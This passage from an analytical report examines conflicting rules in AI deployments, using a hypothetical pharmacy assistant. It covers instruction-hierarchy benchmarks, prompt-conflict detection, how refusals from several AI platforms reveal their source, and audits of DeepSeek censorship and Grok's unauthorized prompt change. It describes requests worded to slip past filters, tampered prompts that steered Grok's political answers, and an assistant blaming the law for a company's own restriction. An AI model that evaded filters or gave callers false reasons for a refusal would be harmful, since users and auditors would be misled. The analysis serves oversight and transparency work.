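The ranking resolves a conflict between R4 and R2 in R2's favor. Even if the model treats the poison line as a warning, R2 ranks higher, so the caller still gets the number. This works only while R4 stays in a user message. The application sets each message's role, and if it copied the user's settings into the chain's prompt, R4 would have the same authority as R2.

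Neither public authority is a party in the conversation, so R1 and R2 both have the rank of the company that passed them on. R3, the chain's own policy about unsold medicines, also has that rank, which makes it equal to an act of parliament. The rule that later messages take precedence does not break the tie, because all three rules are in one message. If the chain sent R2 in a second developer message, R2 would win. If it kept R2 in a document for the assistant to look up, R2 would be tool output and have no authority unless the prompt granted it some.

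R1 arguably belongs at a higher level, because OpenAI's root rules bar the model from behaviour that would violate laws, but R2 may be law too. If breaking either rule broke a root principle, the model would have to default to inaction, which in practice means stating no dose, and that obeys R1 but breaks R2. If the model also withheld the poison line, it would break the half of R2 that does not conflict with R1.

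The Spec also allows the model to decide that R1 looks like a mistake in an emergency, since whoever wrote it can hardly have meant to keep this caller from safety advice. The chain could prevent this guesswork by giving R2 priority in the prompt, as it could in a classifier's policy, but it would then be ranking one public authority above another.

### More than five levels

The tie arises partly because the ranking has too few levels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a few fixed roles cannot describe the sources an agent deals with. A coding agent may get instructions from a system prompt, files that teach it skills and descriptions of its tools, each trusted to a different degree. In a group chat, administrators, moderators and ordinary members would all share the "user" level.

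To solve this, they wrap each instruction in a tag that gives its rank and add a general rule that the better rank wins. The model first follows the usual order of roles, then uses the tags to rank instructions within a role. This suits the pharmacy, where one prompt contains rules from three parties.

To test whether models can follow such ranks, Zhang and colleagues built 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short Python program under twelve style rules. In one task, the first-ranked rule requires the MIT licence notice, the second requires the Apache one, and the tenth forbids any licence notice. The researchers wrote the style rules by hand in groups, so that only rules within a group can conflict. They used a program to assign the ranks at random and check the results.

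The other 426 tasks adapt instructions for 46 real agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules that contradict the existing ones. For example, a therapy agent was told to share stories about breakups, to share only stories about work, and never to share personal stories. The last rule had the highest rank. A model passes a task only if it obeys every winning rule and, in the coding tasks, its program works.

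Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 led with 60.9%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 50.4%. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 26% of the non-coding half.

A model fails a task if it breaks any one rule, so small error rates add up, as they do when a classifier reads several policies. GPT-5.4 obeyed all six winning rules in 67.9% of coding tasks. A model that obeyed each rule about 94% of the time would get roughly the same result if its errors were independent.

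Some of the failures may also be due to errors in the benchmark. A person who reviewed 100 of the rules written by Claude found that the automatic check matched the rule in 81 cases, was unclear in 11 and was wrong in 8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. The highest attainable score may be lower for the adapted tasks, since one task can depend on several such checks.

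The researchers then varied the number of ranks in the coding tasks and kept the number of winning rules at six:

| Ranks | Rules in the prompt | Average number of conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.8 |

The test covered six models, and accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one row to the next. Between the first row and the last, the loss ranged from 6.8 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the additional ranks, but the number of conflicts also rose. With six ranks there were no conflicts, so a model could ignore the ranks and still get everything right. The experiment shows that models do worse when they have more conflicts to resolve by rank, but it cannot show that a twelfth rank is harder to handle than a third.

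How the ranks are written affects performance, although it should not. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "first, second, third" with priority scores in which the larger number wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Shifting the priority scores by up to three, without changing their order, reversed the pass or fail result in 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks, though some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Reasoning helps GPT-5.4 a great deal, as it passed only 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning switched off.

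All of this tests whether a model obeys a ranking that someone else supplied. The chain could rank R1 above R2 or the reverse, and a perfectly obedient model would follow either ranking. If the chain ranked them equally, a model following Zhang and colleagues' instructions would apply the rule that came later in the prompt, so whether the caller hears the dose would depend on the order of the paragraphs.

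### Arbiter's search for conflicts in a prompt

Nobody will assign ranks to R1 and R2 without first noticing that they conflict. A model that meets two contradictory instructions usually just picks one, with no error or warning. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, therefore examines the prompt before a model acts on it. His main example is the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran to 1,490 lines in the version he studied. The method has three steps:

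1. Cut the prompt into blocks and label each one with its scope, meaning the topics or tools it governs, and its type: a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information. Claude Code's prompt produced 56 blocks.
2. Discard the combinations that cannot matter, such as two blocks with no topic in common. This left 100 to 200 pairs to examine.
3. Apply five tests to the remaining pairs. Ordinary code looks for verbatim repetition and unclear markers of priority. The tests for contradiction, overlap and hidden dependency use a language model, in the first case together with code.

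Mason reports 21 patterns:

| Pattern | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | always use the to-do list tool; never use it when saving changes to the code |
| Overlap | 13 | three differently worded rules to read a file before editing it |
| Unclear priority | 2 | run steps in parallel; follow this exact sequence |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | planning mode restricts the editing tools; a general rule forbids changing files from the command line |

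All four contradictions arise because the prompt's section on the to-do list tool requires using it everywhere, while the instructions for saving changes and submitting them for review forbid using it. A human reader would probably treat the ban as an exception to the general rule, much as lawyers let a specific rule override a general one, but the prompt does not establish that priority.

The overlaps are harmless for now, but they become conflicts when somebody edits one copy of a rule and forgets the other two. This could easily happen in a rule stack that restates the same law in several places.

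Mason judges that 20 of the 21 patterns are statically detectable, because a program would find them by comparing scopes and types, without a language model. The exception is the planning-mode problem, where the agent may be left with no permitted way to change a file. The high proportion is encouraging for anyone who wants to check prose rules without translating them into Cedar. But such a program needs the labels, which Mason wrote by hand, and most of the interpretation happens when a person decides which topics a paragraph governs.

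In the pharmacy's prompt, whether the program finds the conflict behind request A depends on that step. If the labeller gives both R1 and R2 the scope "doses", the program compares a prohibition with a mandate on the same topic and reports the conflict. If the labeller instead gives R1 the scope "prescription medicines" and R2 the scope "emergencies", the rules share no topic, so the second step discards the pair before any test runs.

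Mason was also the only person who labelled the 21 patterns, which serve both as his result and as the standard for judging the method. Nobody knows how many conflicts he missed or how many of the 21 a second reader would reject. The figure of 20 out of 21 therefore depends on one expert's judgment of one company's prompt. Mason published no separate test of how accurately the automated rules find these patterns.

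Comparing rules in pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more rules, even if every pair is labeled correctly. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to give the poison line's number, another limits every reply to one sentence, and a third requires each reply to begin with a separate sentence identifying the assistant as an AI. The assistant can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

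Mason asked a series of language models to read three companies' prompts and note whatever they found interesting, to find problems that no rule describes. They produced 152 findings for about 27 cents. One finding was that users of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can save preferences, but the form in its prompt for summarising a long conversation has no field for them. A preference such as R4 could then disappear halfway through a session, although no two instructions contradict each other. Mason cites a Google bug report as confirmation, but that report concerned an endless loop in the same component, and Google's fix did not deal with saved preferences. In a correction from October 2026, he acknowledges that nobody recorded whether each finding was correct, so the error rate is unknown.

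He also argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot be the one that detects it. His own data suggest a weaker conclusion, since Claude Opus 4.6, the first model to read Claude Code's prompt, reported structural contradictions, among other things. A model may well find conflicts in its own instructions when asked to look for them instead of carrying them out.

### The same instructions in four languages

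*Arbiter* examines text, so it cannot show which of two contradictory instructions a model follows. Mason (2026) tested behaviour with the same 56 blocks in *Imperative Interference*. He had Gemini Flash 2.0 translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and gave each version to four models. The user always wrote in English. Twenty-two short tests, each run three times, measured how well a model followed particular blocks.

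One test covered the ban on using the to-do list tool while saving changes, which is one side of the four contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a perfect 1 with the English prompt and 0 with the Mandarin one, while Gemini scored 0 in English and 1 in Mandarin. Gemini's difference is doubtful, because Mason reports that it scored 0 on this test in every language in a later experiment. Haiku failed in Mandarin in both experiments, so for that model, at least, translating the prompt reversed the result even though the translation was meant to change nothing.

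Mason then replaced the ban's conditional wording with a flat list of entries such as "Disabled" followed by the tool's name. Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1. Across the four models, the variance between languages fell by 81%, a larger change than in any of the 21 tests whose instructions he had not edited. The reported p-value of 0.045 is 1 in 22, the lowest possible in this comparison, so a single larger change among the other tests would have made the result non-significant.

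Mason also removed blocks one at a time to see how the instructions affect one another. Haiku's average score fell when he removed any of the 22 removable blocks in English, but rose for most of them in Spanish. Mason describes the English instructions as cooperating and the Spanish ones as competing. When he removed blocks in pairs, however, the average change was −0.116 in English and only +0.010 in Spanish. The near-zero change in Spanish suggests that the instructions had stopped helping one another, which is a weaker effect than competition. Mason did not test whether the difference between the two languages was statistically significant.

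After Mason rewrote three of the Spanish commands as statements of fact, the average moved to −0.055, and some blocks that he had not rewritten also began to help. He suggests that orders carry different force in different languages and that models have learned these social conventions. But no native speaker checked the translations, and the rewritten lines may simply have been clearer. The model also judged its own answers in some of the tests, and Mason gives the number of such tests as seven in one place and eighteen in another.

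For a rule stack, the result for the single ban matters more than the theory. Suppose the pharmacy chain works in a country with two official languages and keeps its prompt in both. Even if a reviewer confirmed that both versions contain the same four rules with the same ranks, the assistant might follow R1 in one language and R2 in the other.

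## What a refusal reports about who imposed it

If the assistant follows R1 in one language and R2 in the other, callers and auditors need a way to tell which rule caused a refusal. The refusal may help identify the rule, depending on which layer produced it. A filter usually attaches a code to its decision, while a model that declines a request just writes a sentence.

### Three kinds of refusal on the Claude API

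Companies build on Anthropic's Claude models through an API, a connection between programs. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal there can take three forms:

- A safety classifier stops the response. The field `stop_reason` then contains "refusal", and another field holds a category and a short explanation.
- The request fails a check on its input or on copyright, and the API returns a 400 error, the web's general code for a bad request.
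- Claude itself declines, and the response is ordinary text.

A program can recognise the classifier's refusal and the error without reading any prose, but the model's own refusal, such as "I can't help with that", arrives in the same format as an answer. If the pharmacy chain puts R1 to R3 in its prompt, every refusal under those rules will arrive in that format.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories for the classifier's refusals:

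| Category | What the request could do | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | enable cyber harm, such as malware | no |
| `bio` | enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | yes |
| `frontier_llm` | help to develop competing AI models | yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | yes |
| `general_harms` | fall under another part of the usage policy | no |

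Some refusals fit none of these, and then both the category and the explanation are empty.

A refusal can enforce a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, as `frontier_llm` does, though a developer who saw only the word "refusal" might assume that the request was dangerous. `frontier_llm` appears in the same field as `bio`, and the categories in that field distinguish Anthropic's reasons for refusing but not who imposed the restriction. If a government had required Anthropic to block certain biological requests, the developer would presumably see the same `bio` category.

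Anthropic bills for these early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, which suggests that a `cyber` refusal is more likely to be a mistake than a `bio` one.

Even a correct category can mislead someone about who caused the refusal. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal usually comes from wording that asks Claude to write out its reasoning, which can be in the system prompt or a tool's description. Suppose the chain's prompt told the assistant to fill in a "reasoning" field on every call. A caller who asked about opening hours could then be refused because the chain's prompt broke Anthropic's rule. A harmless question can also be refused because of an earlier turn, since refusals continue until the developer removes that turn or clears the conversation.

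Developers can have the API send a refused request to another Claude model. The response then records which model declined, which one answered and the category of the refusal. For about an hour afterward, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those turns contain no record of a refusal because no model declined them. An auditor who looked at only one of them would see which model answered but not why that model was used.

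All of this information goes to the developer. Anthropic recommends that developers write their own message for users, so users may see none of it.

### Filter codes from Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, reports a blocked prompt and a blocked reply in different fields, as Google Cloud explains. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the codes that can appear there. Some give a good idea of who was responsible:

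- `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` comes from a filter that customers cannot configure, usually because of child sexual abuse material.
- `BLOCKLIST` means that the text contained a term from a configured blocklist, which points to the customer, though the code does not identify who asked for the term.
- `OTHER` can mean that the prompt was in an unsupported language or that it contained some other harmful content, so it does not even separate a technical limit from a rule.

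The code `SAFETY` marks a block that depends on choices by both Google and its customer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that Google defines four categories of harm and scores each reply for them, while the customer sets the threshold for blocking. One of Google's sample programs sets every filter to its strictest level, instructs the model to "Be as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the reply as harassment, with a "medium" score for both probability and severity.

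If the developer had chosen to block only "high" scores, the insults aimed at the universe would have gone through. The developer asked for the insults and chose the setting that blocked them, while Google decided what counts as harassment. In another example, a reply gets a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content, which is "high", so every setting that blocks anything would have stopped it. An auditor can work out how much the developer's choice mattered by comparing the score with the threshold, but the response normally omits the threshold, so the auditor also needs the original settings.

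The scores may also be missing, because the configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and a filter that is off returns no scores. A deployer who keeps the default will probably receive most refusals as text generated by Gemini itself.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, gives similar detail. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which covers the older version of its portal, describes a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a separate value that shows whether the filter blocked the text. Customers can get these annotations even from filters set not to block. The pharmacy chain could therefore find out how often overdose calls score as self-harm before it sets that filter to block.

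When a customer's blocklist stops a prompt, Azure's error message can include the list's ID. If the chain kept the medicines it does not sell in a list called "company-unsold-medicines", that ID would nearly identify both the rule and who imposed it. Azure can also flag generated code that matches a public GitHub repository, and it then returns the repository's address and licence. Filter output rarely points to an outside party whose terms may apply, as it does here.

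Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers build a guardrail from several types of policy. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* lists separate results for topics, words, harmful content, sensitive information, grounding in source material and automated reasoning. The fuller trace in *GuardrailTraceAssessment* adds a reason for the action and the model's own output. That output could help in an audit because it may show what the caller would have received without the guardrail.

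However, the customer has to turn on the trace. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* describes it as an optional setting, alongside the guardrail's ID and version number. An auditor should be able to use the version number to find the text in force at the time. But the chain can also run a guardrail marked "DRAFT" instead of a numbered version, and the draft's text may have changed since.

### Cedar's determining policies

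When Cedar decides on a call, it returns the IDs of the *determining policies*, the rules that produced the decision. According to Cedar's documentation, the list contains every matching `permit` if the call is allowed and every matching `forbid` if it is denied. If Cedar denies a call because no rule matches, the list is empty.

This handles request C very well. Suppose the chain adds R3 to its rules for the dose-lookup tool, as a `forbid` on medicines the chain does not sell. When an unverified caller asks for the usual dose of such a medicine, the list contains both R1 and R3, so an auditor can see at once that either rule alone would have caused the refusal.

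Request A produces the same list. R2's `permit` also matches, but Cedar leaves it out because the prohibitions override it. So when the national law overrides the regional authority's emergency rule, the record is identical to that of a routine refusal. In a similar example from Cedar's documentation, one rule lets Jane do anything with a holiday photo and another forbids anyone but the owner to view private photos. The response to Jane's request lists only the prohibition.

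When the list is empty, there is no rule whose author could be identified. Suppose someone at the chain deletes the general permission to look up doses, and a verified customer then asks for the usual dose of a medicine that the chain sells. None of the prohibitions applies, but Cedar still denies the lookup and lists nothing. AWS describes the same behaviour in its own authorisation service. The list would also be empty if the permission had never existed, so an auditor would need the rules' edit history to find out who deleted it and when.

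If Cedar cannot evaluate a rule, for example because a field is missing, it skips the rule and records the error separately. A denial with an empty list and an error may therefore mean that a permit rule exists but could not be evaluated.

Skipping a faulty prohibition has the opposite effect. If the assistant left out the field that marks a medicine as prescription-only, and the software accepted the request without it, R1 would produce an error. Cedar would skip R1, apply the company's general permission and allow an unverified caller's lookup. It would report the company's permission as the determining policy and list R1 only among the errors.

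Cedar's designers chose this method because one broken rule could otherwise block every request to an application. They point out that an application can check the errors and decide differently. The pharmacy chain should probably refuse any lookup for which R1 produces an error, because R1 is a law.

### The layer is not the party

The table compares what a developer can learn from each kind of refusal:

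| Source of the refusal | Layer | Category | Rule | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, classifier | yes | usually | no | only by inference |
| Claude API, validation error | yes | error code | no | no |
| Claude's own text | no | no | only if the model mentions it | only if the model mentions it |
| Vertex AI filters | usually | for configurable filters | no | only by inference |
| Azure filters | yes | yes, often with a severity | ID of a custom blocklist | only by inference |
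| Bedrock trace, if enabled | yes | type of policy | not by the type alone | only by inference |
| Cedar | yes | no | IDs, or none under default deny | only if the ID includes it |

None of these systems has a standard field for the party that imposed a rule. The layer that refused is sometimes a reasonable clue, since a filter that customers can't change must belong to the provider. It is a poor clue for anything the deployer configures. For example, the chain could put both R1 and R3 into a Bedrock guardrail as forbidden topics, and the trace would record the same type of refusal whether the rule came from national law or the company's stock policy.

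The reverse also happens, because the same rule can sit in different layers. For request B, where R3 alone causes the refusal, what the developer sees depends on where an engineer put R3:

- in the prompt, it produces ordinary text without a code;
- in a blocklist on Vertex AI, it produces `BLOCKLIST`;
- in a Bedrock guardrail, it produces a result under the topic policy;
- in Cedar, as a condition on a tool that looks up medicines, it produces R3's ID.

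The party and the rule are the same each time. A monitoring system that counted codes would miss all of the chain's restrictions in the first version, and someone reading the counts might conclude that the company hardly restricted anything.

The chain could easily fix most of this by recording a party for every rule, much as ODRL does with its assigner property. In Cedar, it could use IDs such as "R1-national-parliament". But somebody has to choose the label. If the chain blocked the doses of all medicines as a precaution and kept the label, the record would wrongly list parliament as the source of the company's own restriction.

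### The reasons models give

When the model itself refuses, its own words are often the only evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted such refusals by the reason they contain. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. In 77% of cases, the model wrote a reply that did not do what the prompt asked. These refusals gave the following reasons:

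| Reason | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| Policy: the model's rules, guidelines or programming do not allow it | 6% |
| Capacity: the model is unable to do it | 1% |

Only the "policy" reasons refer to a rule that someone gave the model, and the category does not separate the model maker's rules from the deployer's. References to the law count as "ethics", so a refusal that cites a statute is grouped with one that describes the request as wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish the two categories by where the model places responsibility. Policy reasons attribute the limit to an outside authority, while ethics reasons present the judgement as the model's own.

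The small figures are approximate. In a check of 77 refusals, GPT-5.5 chose a different reason from the label people had agreed on in 5 cases, which is about the size of the whole "policy" category. The differences between models are much larger than this. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

In another 2% of cases, a provider's filter blocked the request and returned only an error. Li and colleagues call this "a maximally bare refusal" and left these cases out of the analysis because the model had written nothing.

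Every prompt in the test was harmful, so a moral reason was often appropriate. The shares might be very different for harmless questions that a company has banned. A model might wrongly give moral reasons there too, out of habit, but nobody can estimate from these prompts how often that would happen.

### What the makers require models to disclose

The model makers' documents give users only limited help. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI requires a model to say explicitly when it cannot follow an instruction, with exceptions for privileged information. But the passage concerns instructions the model is unable to follow, not those that a higher-ranking instruction overrides. Read literally, it does not require the pharmacy assistant to tell a caller that R3 exists.

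OpenAI commits to more openness in its own consumer products. ChatGPT users should be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour and the reasons for them, including significant changes that OpenAI makes because of local law. As with safety-critical information, deployers need not do the same.

The deployer may not know all the rules either. OpenAI can add system messages to a conversation, and it acknowledges that developers may not know what these messages contain or even that they exist. If one of them caused a refusal, the pharmacy chain, like its customer, might not know why.

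Under Anthropic's constitution, whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It may keep a system prompt confidential, but it should basically never lie, which rules out making up a reason. These rules don't give users a right to know who imposed the refusal.

### Request B in the model's words

The caller in request B asks what a medicine is for, and only the company's R3 forbids an answer. The assistant could refuse in several ways:

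| Possible reply | Accuracy | What the caller may do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this medicine." | true, but names no party | ask somewhere else, or give up |
| "This pharmacy has asked me not to discuss medicines it doesn't sell." | names the rule and the party | ask another pharmacy |
| "For your safety, I can't discuss this medicine." | gives a false reason | worry that the medicine is dangerous |
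| "The law doesn't allow me to discuss prescription medicines." | blames the wrong party | assume that every pharmacy will refuse |

The model can easily give the legal explanation by mistake, because R1 is in the same prompt, concerns prescription medicines, and sounds like a better reason than the chain's stock list. This mistake can leave the caller with a false belief even without any intent to deceive.

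The mistake also happens to benefit the chain, because callers who blame the law for the company's own restriction have no reason to ring a competitor. The chain therefore has little commercial incentive to look for the error, and customers are unlikely to report it because the explanation sounds plausible.

Anthropic's minimum would allow the first reply and rule out the false ones. The first reply is honest, but the caller can't tell from it whether another pharmacy would answer.

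### Whether deployers may keep their rules confidential

A deployer can have good reasons for not disclosing its rules. A competitor could copy a carefully written prompt, and someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can word a request to get past it. Anthropic already charges for certain refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. A rule may also reveal a business plan, for example that the chain will soon stop selling a medicine.

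Most of these reasons apply much more to a rule's wording or threshold than to who imposed it. A competitor would learn nothing from the second reply in the table that it could not learn from the chain's shelves. The case for secrecy is even weaker for R1, because it is a published law that anyone can read.

Naming the party that imposed a refusal gives some help to people with bad intentions. Someone who learns that the deployer imposed it, not the model maker, knows that the same model will probably answer on another service. But the caller in request B needs this information for a legitimate purpose. A provider could reasonably withhold the source of a refusal for dangerous requests and still disclose the source of ordinary commercial restrictions.

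OpenAI's argument for giving deployers broad latitude also depends on disclosure. OpenAI trusts that deployers who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. However, customers will leave over a restriction only if they know the deployer imposed it. A caller who thinks parliament has banned the answer will not take their business elsewhere. OpenAI adds that people can always use its own, more transparent products, but this caller has no reason to try those either.

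The chain could protect its prompt and still tell callers who imposed a refusal by keeping the full record internally and showing them a short message. For request C, the message would have to mention both the law and the company's policy. Ordinary software could choose the message from the rules' IDs, which would prevent the model from inventing a reason. If R3 exists only as a sentence in the prompt, the software has no ID to look up, and the caller has to rely on whatever the model writes.

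## Finding out who imposed a restriction when nothing reports it

When a refusal comes without a code or a rule ID, an auditor can look for its source by sending the same requests to two configurations of the system that differ in one layer and comparing the replies. If the pharmacy assistant refuses request B with the chain's prompt and answers it without the prompt, the prompt caused the refusal. The auditor can test a single rule in a classifier's policy the same way, by deleting the rule and sending the requests again.

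### What the comparison needs

To measure what a filter does, the auditor needs access to the model without the filter, through either published weights or a plain endpoint, which is a provider's connection to the model without the product's prompt and filters. Outsiders do not have a closed model's weights, and an endpoint that looks plain may still contain a filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between a closed model's own behaviour and external filtering as "empirically opaque".

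When a model's weights are published, an auditor can compare the maker's own service with another company's copy, but the two may differ in several ways at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways that hosted versions of the same open model differ, including safety wrappers, maximum text length and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

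A result of "no difference" also needs care. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attached images affect refusals, ran one small model's weights on two serving systems. Very few cases came out differently, so a nonsignificant test result would have proved little. The study instead reports the ranges of differences that fit the data. The widest ran from 8 percentage points in one direction to 1 point in the other, which rules out a 10-point gap but not a 5-point one.

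### DeepSeek's app and its published weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, server-side filters in the company's own app monitor prompts and replies, and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reported in February 2025 that the censorship seemed to be absent when the model ran locally. If so, the restriction would come entirely from the service.

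Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *R1dacted*. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from social media and from a language model. They dropped every question that any of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that DeepSeek-R1 censored. They report that the restriction persists when someone runs the model privately, so it must be in the weights.

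DeepSeek-R1 censors 100% of those prompts in English, but only because the researchers selected prompts that it censored. In a more informative second test, they generated 30 new questions for each of 96 topics and kept them all, whether or not the model censored them. It censored all 30 on 66 of the topics, and the lowest rate they report for any topic is two-thirds.

Here, "censored" covers more than open refusals, which made up only 2.7% of the 10,030 replies. In the rest, the model skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censored replies.

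Naseh and colleagues also tried the 10,030 prompts in translation and on related models:

| Model and language | Censored replies |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, through Microsoft's Azure | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

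The prompts were picked for their English results, so some drop from the English figure was likely in any new test. That selection cannot explain the gap between Chinese and Farsi, since both are translations. The DeepSeek-V3 figure does not show which layer caused the difference, because both the model and the host changed.

The last row may explain the early report that local copies were uncensored. *Distilled* models learn from a larger model's output, and these six have names that begin with "DeepSeek-R1". Someone with an ordinary computer would probably have run one of them instead of the full model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this research as showing that the censorship transfers to the distilled models, but the last row shows that it affected about 30 prompts at most in each of them.

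The service that runs a model can add restrictions of its own. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's API in February and March 2025. The API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which almost certainly came from software around the model.

A cleaner comparison comes from Kimi K2.6, a model made by another Chinese company, Moonshot. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), researchers asked the model questions about company reports. Moonshot's own API refused 20 of them as "high risk". When the researchers sent the same requests to Moonshot's servers through an intermediary, the model answered all 20. The refusals therefore came from the route the requests took, and testing the model's weights would not have revealed them.

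The same study found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. This pattern suggests a shared filter, although similar training could also produce it. Such refusals were rare, with only 18 (0.08%) remaining in the results from 23,736 attempts with eight Chinese models.

DeepSeek's restrictions are therefore in both the app and the model weights. The figures cannot be combined to show what share each layer imposes, because they come from different questions, models and access routes. To measure that share, an auditor would have to send the same questions to the app and to the full published weights, in the same month and language, and count stock answers as well as refusals.

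Even that would not establish who wanted the restriction. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Pan and Xu compared nine Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 political questions and attributed the difference in their answers to Chinese regulation. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, because models from different countries also differ in their training data, architecture and developers' choices. Their caution seems right, since a regulator's demand, a company's nervousness about that regulator and biased training texts could all have the same effect on the weights.

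A model can even acquire a restriction that nobody chose for it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political topics. A company that trained its model on another model's answers could import a rule this way and not know who wrote it.

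### Grok's altered prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations on X. There was never much doubt about which layer was responsible. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change, which xAI said violated its policies, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

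xAI gave the time to within minutes but not the name. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose who had made the change, only that it had got round the existing review of prompt changes. There was a precedent in February, when Grok received an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed that one on a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

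These incidents make it harder to define who counts as a party. The instruction was in xAI's prompt, so any record that attributes prompt rules to the deployer would list xAI as the source. But xAI denies that the rule was the company's. A record has to include who wrote and who approved each change to distinguish a company's decision from one employee's. xAI presumably has this information about the May change, but outsiders have only the company's statement.

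The company responded by publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promising extra checks and a monitoring team. Outsiders can therefore read instructions such as the one to be "extremely skeptical" and see when the text changes. If they can also use the model without that prompt, they can run the comparison themselves and find out which sentence altered an answer.

A published file of prompts does not show who made a change. Readers also cannot confirm that the published text is the text in use, and an edit that bypasses the company's review might not appear in the published copy. The file also does not show behavior the model learned in training.

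When asked how many Jews Hitler killed, Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorized prompt change. An outsider could test that explanation by asking the question with both the altered and the normal prompt, but xAI promised to publish only the prompts it used from then on. Without the altered prompt, nobody outside the company can rule out that the doubt came from the model's training.

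### Two sufficient causes

All these comparisons test whether the system would have refused without a given rule. This test fails for request C, the question about the usual dose, because R1 and R3 would each have caused the refusal alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so an auditor who removes rules one at a time may find no cause, even though the refusal came from these two rules.

The same problem distorts comparisons between layers. Suppose an app receives 100 political questions. Its filter would block 70, and the model would refuse 60 because of its training. 50 questions are in both groups, so the app refuses 80 in total.

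- Without the filter, refusals drop from 80 to 60, so the filter seems to account for 20.
- With the filter but unrestricted weights, refusals drop from 80 to 70, so the weights seem to account for 10.

The other 50 refusals appear in neither count. An auditor who could compare only the app with the published weights would attribute 20 refusals to the filter, although the filter alone would block 70 questions. This kind of comparison measures how many refusals a layer adds to those of the other layers, which can be far fewer than it would produce by itself.

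The remedy is to record every layer's verdict, even after one of them has blocked the request. Suppose the pharmacy chain enforces R1 and R3 with separate filters, and R1's filter runs first. The two kinds of log for request C would be:

| Filter | Log that stops at the first block | Log of every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1, national law | blocked | blocked |
| R3, company | did not run | would have blocked |

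The second log is more useful because it records whether each rule would have been enough on its own to impose the restriction. Cedar's list of determining policies already shows this for prohibitions inside one gateway, but it doesn't cover a filter or prompt elsewhere in the system.

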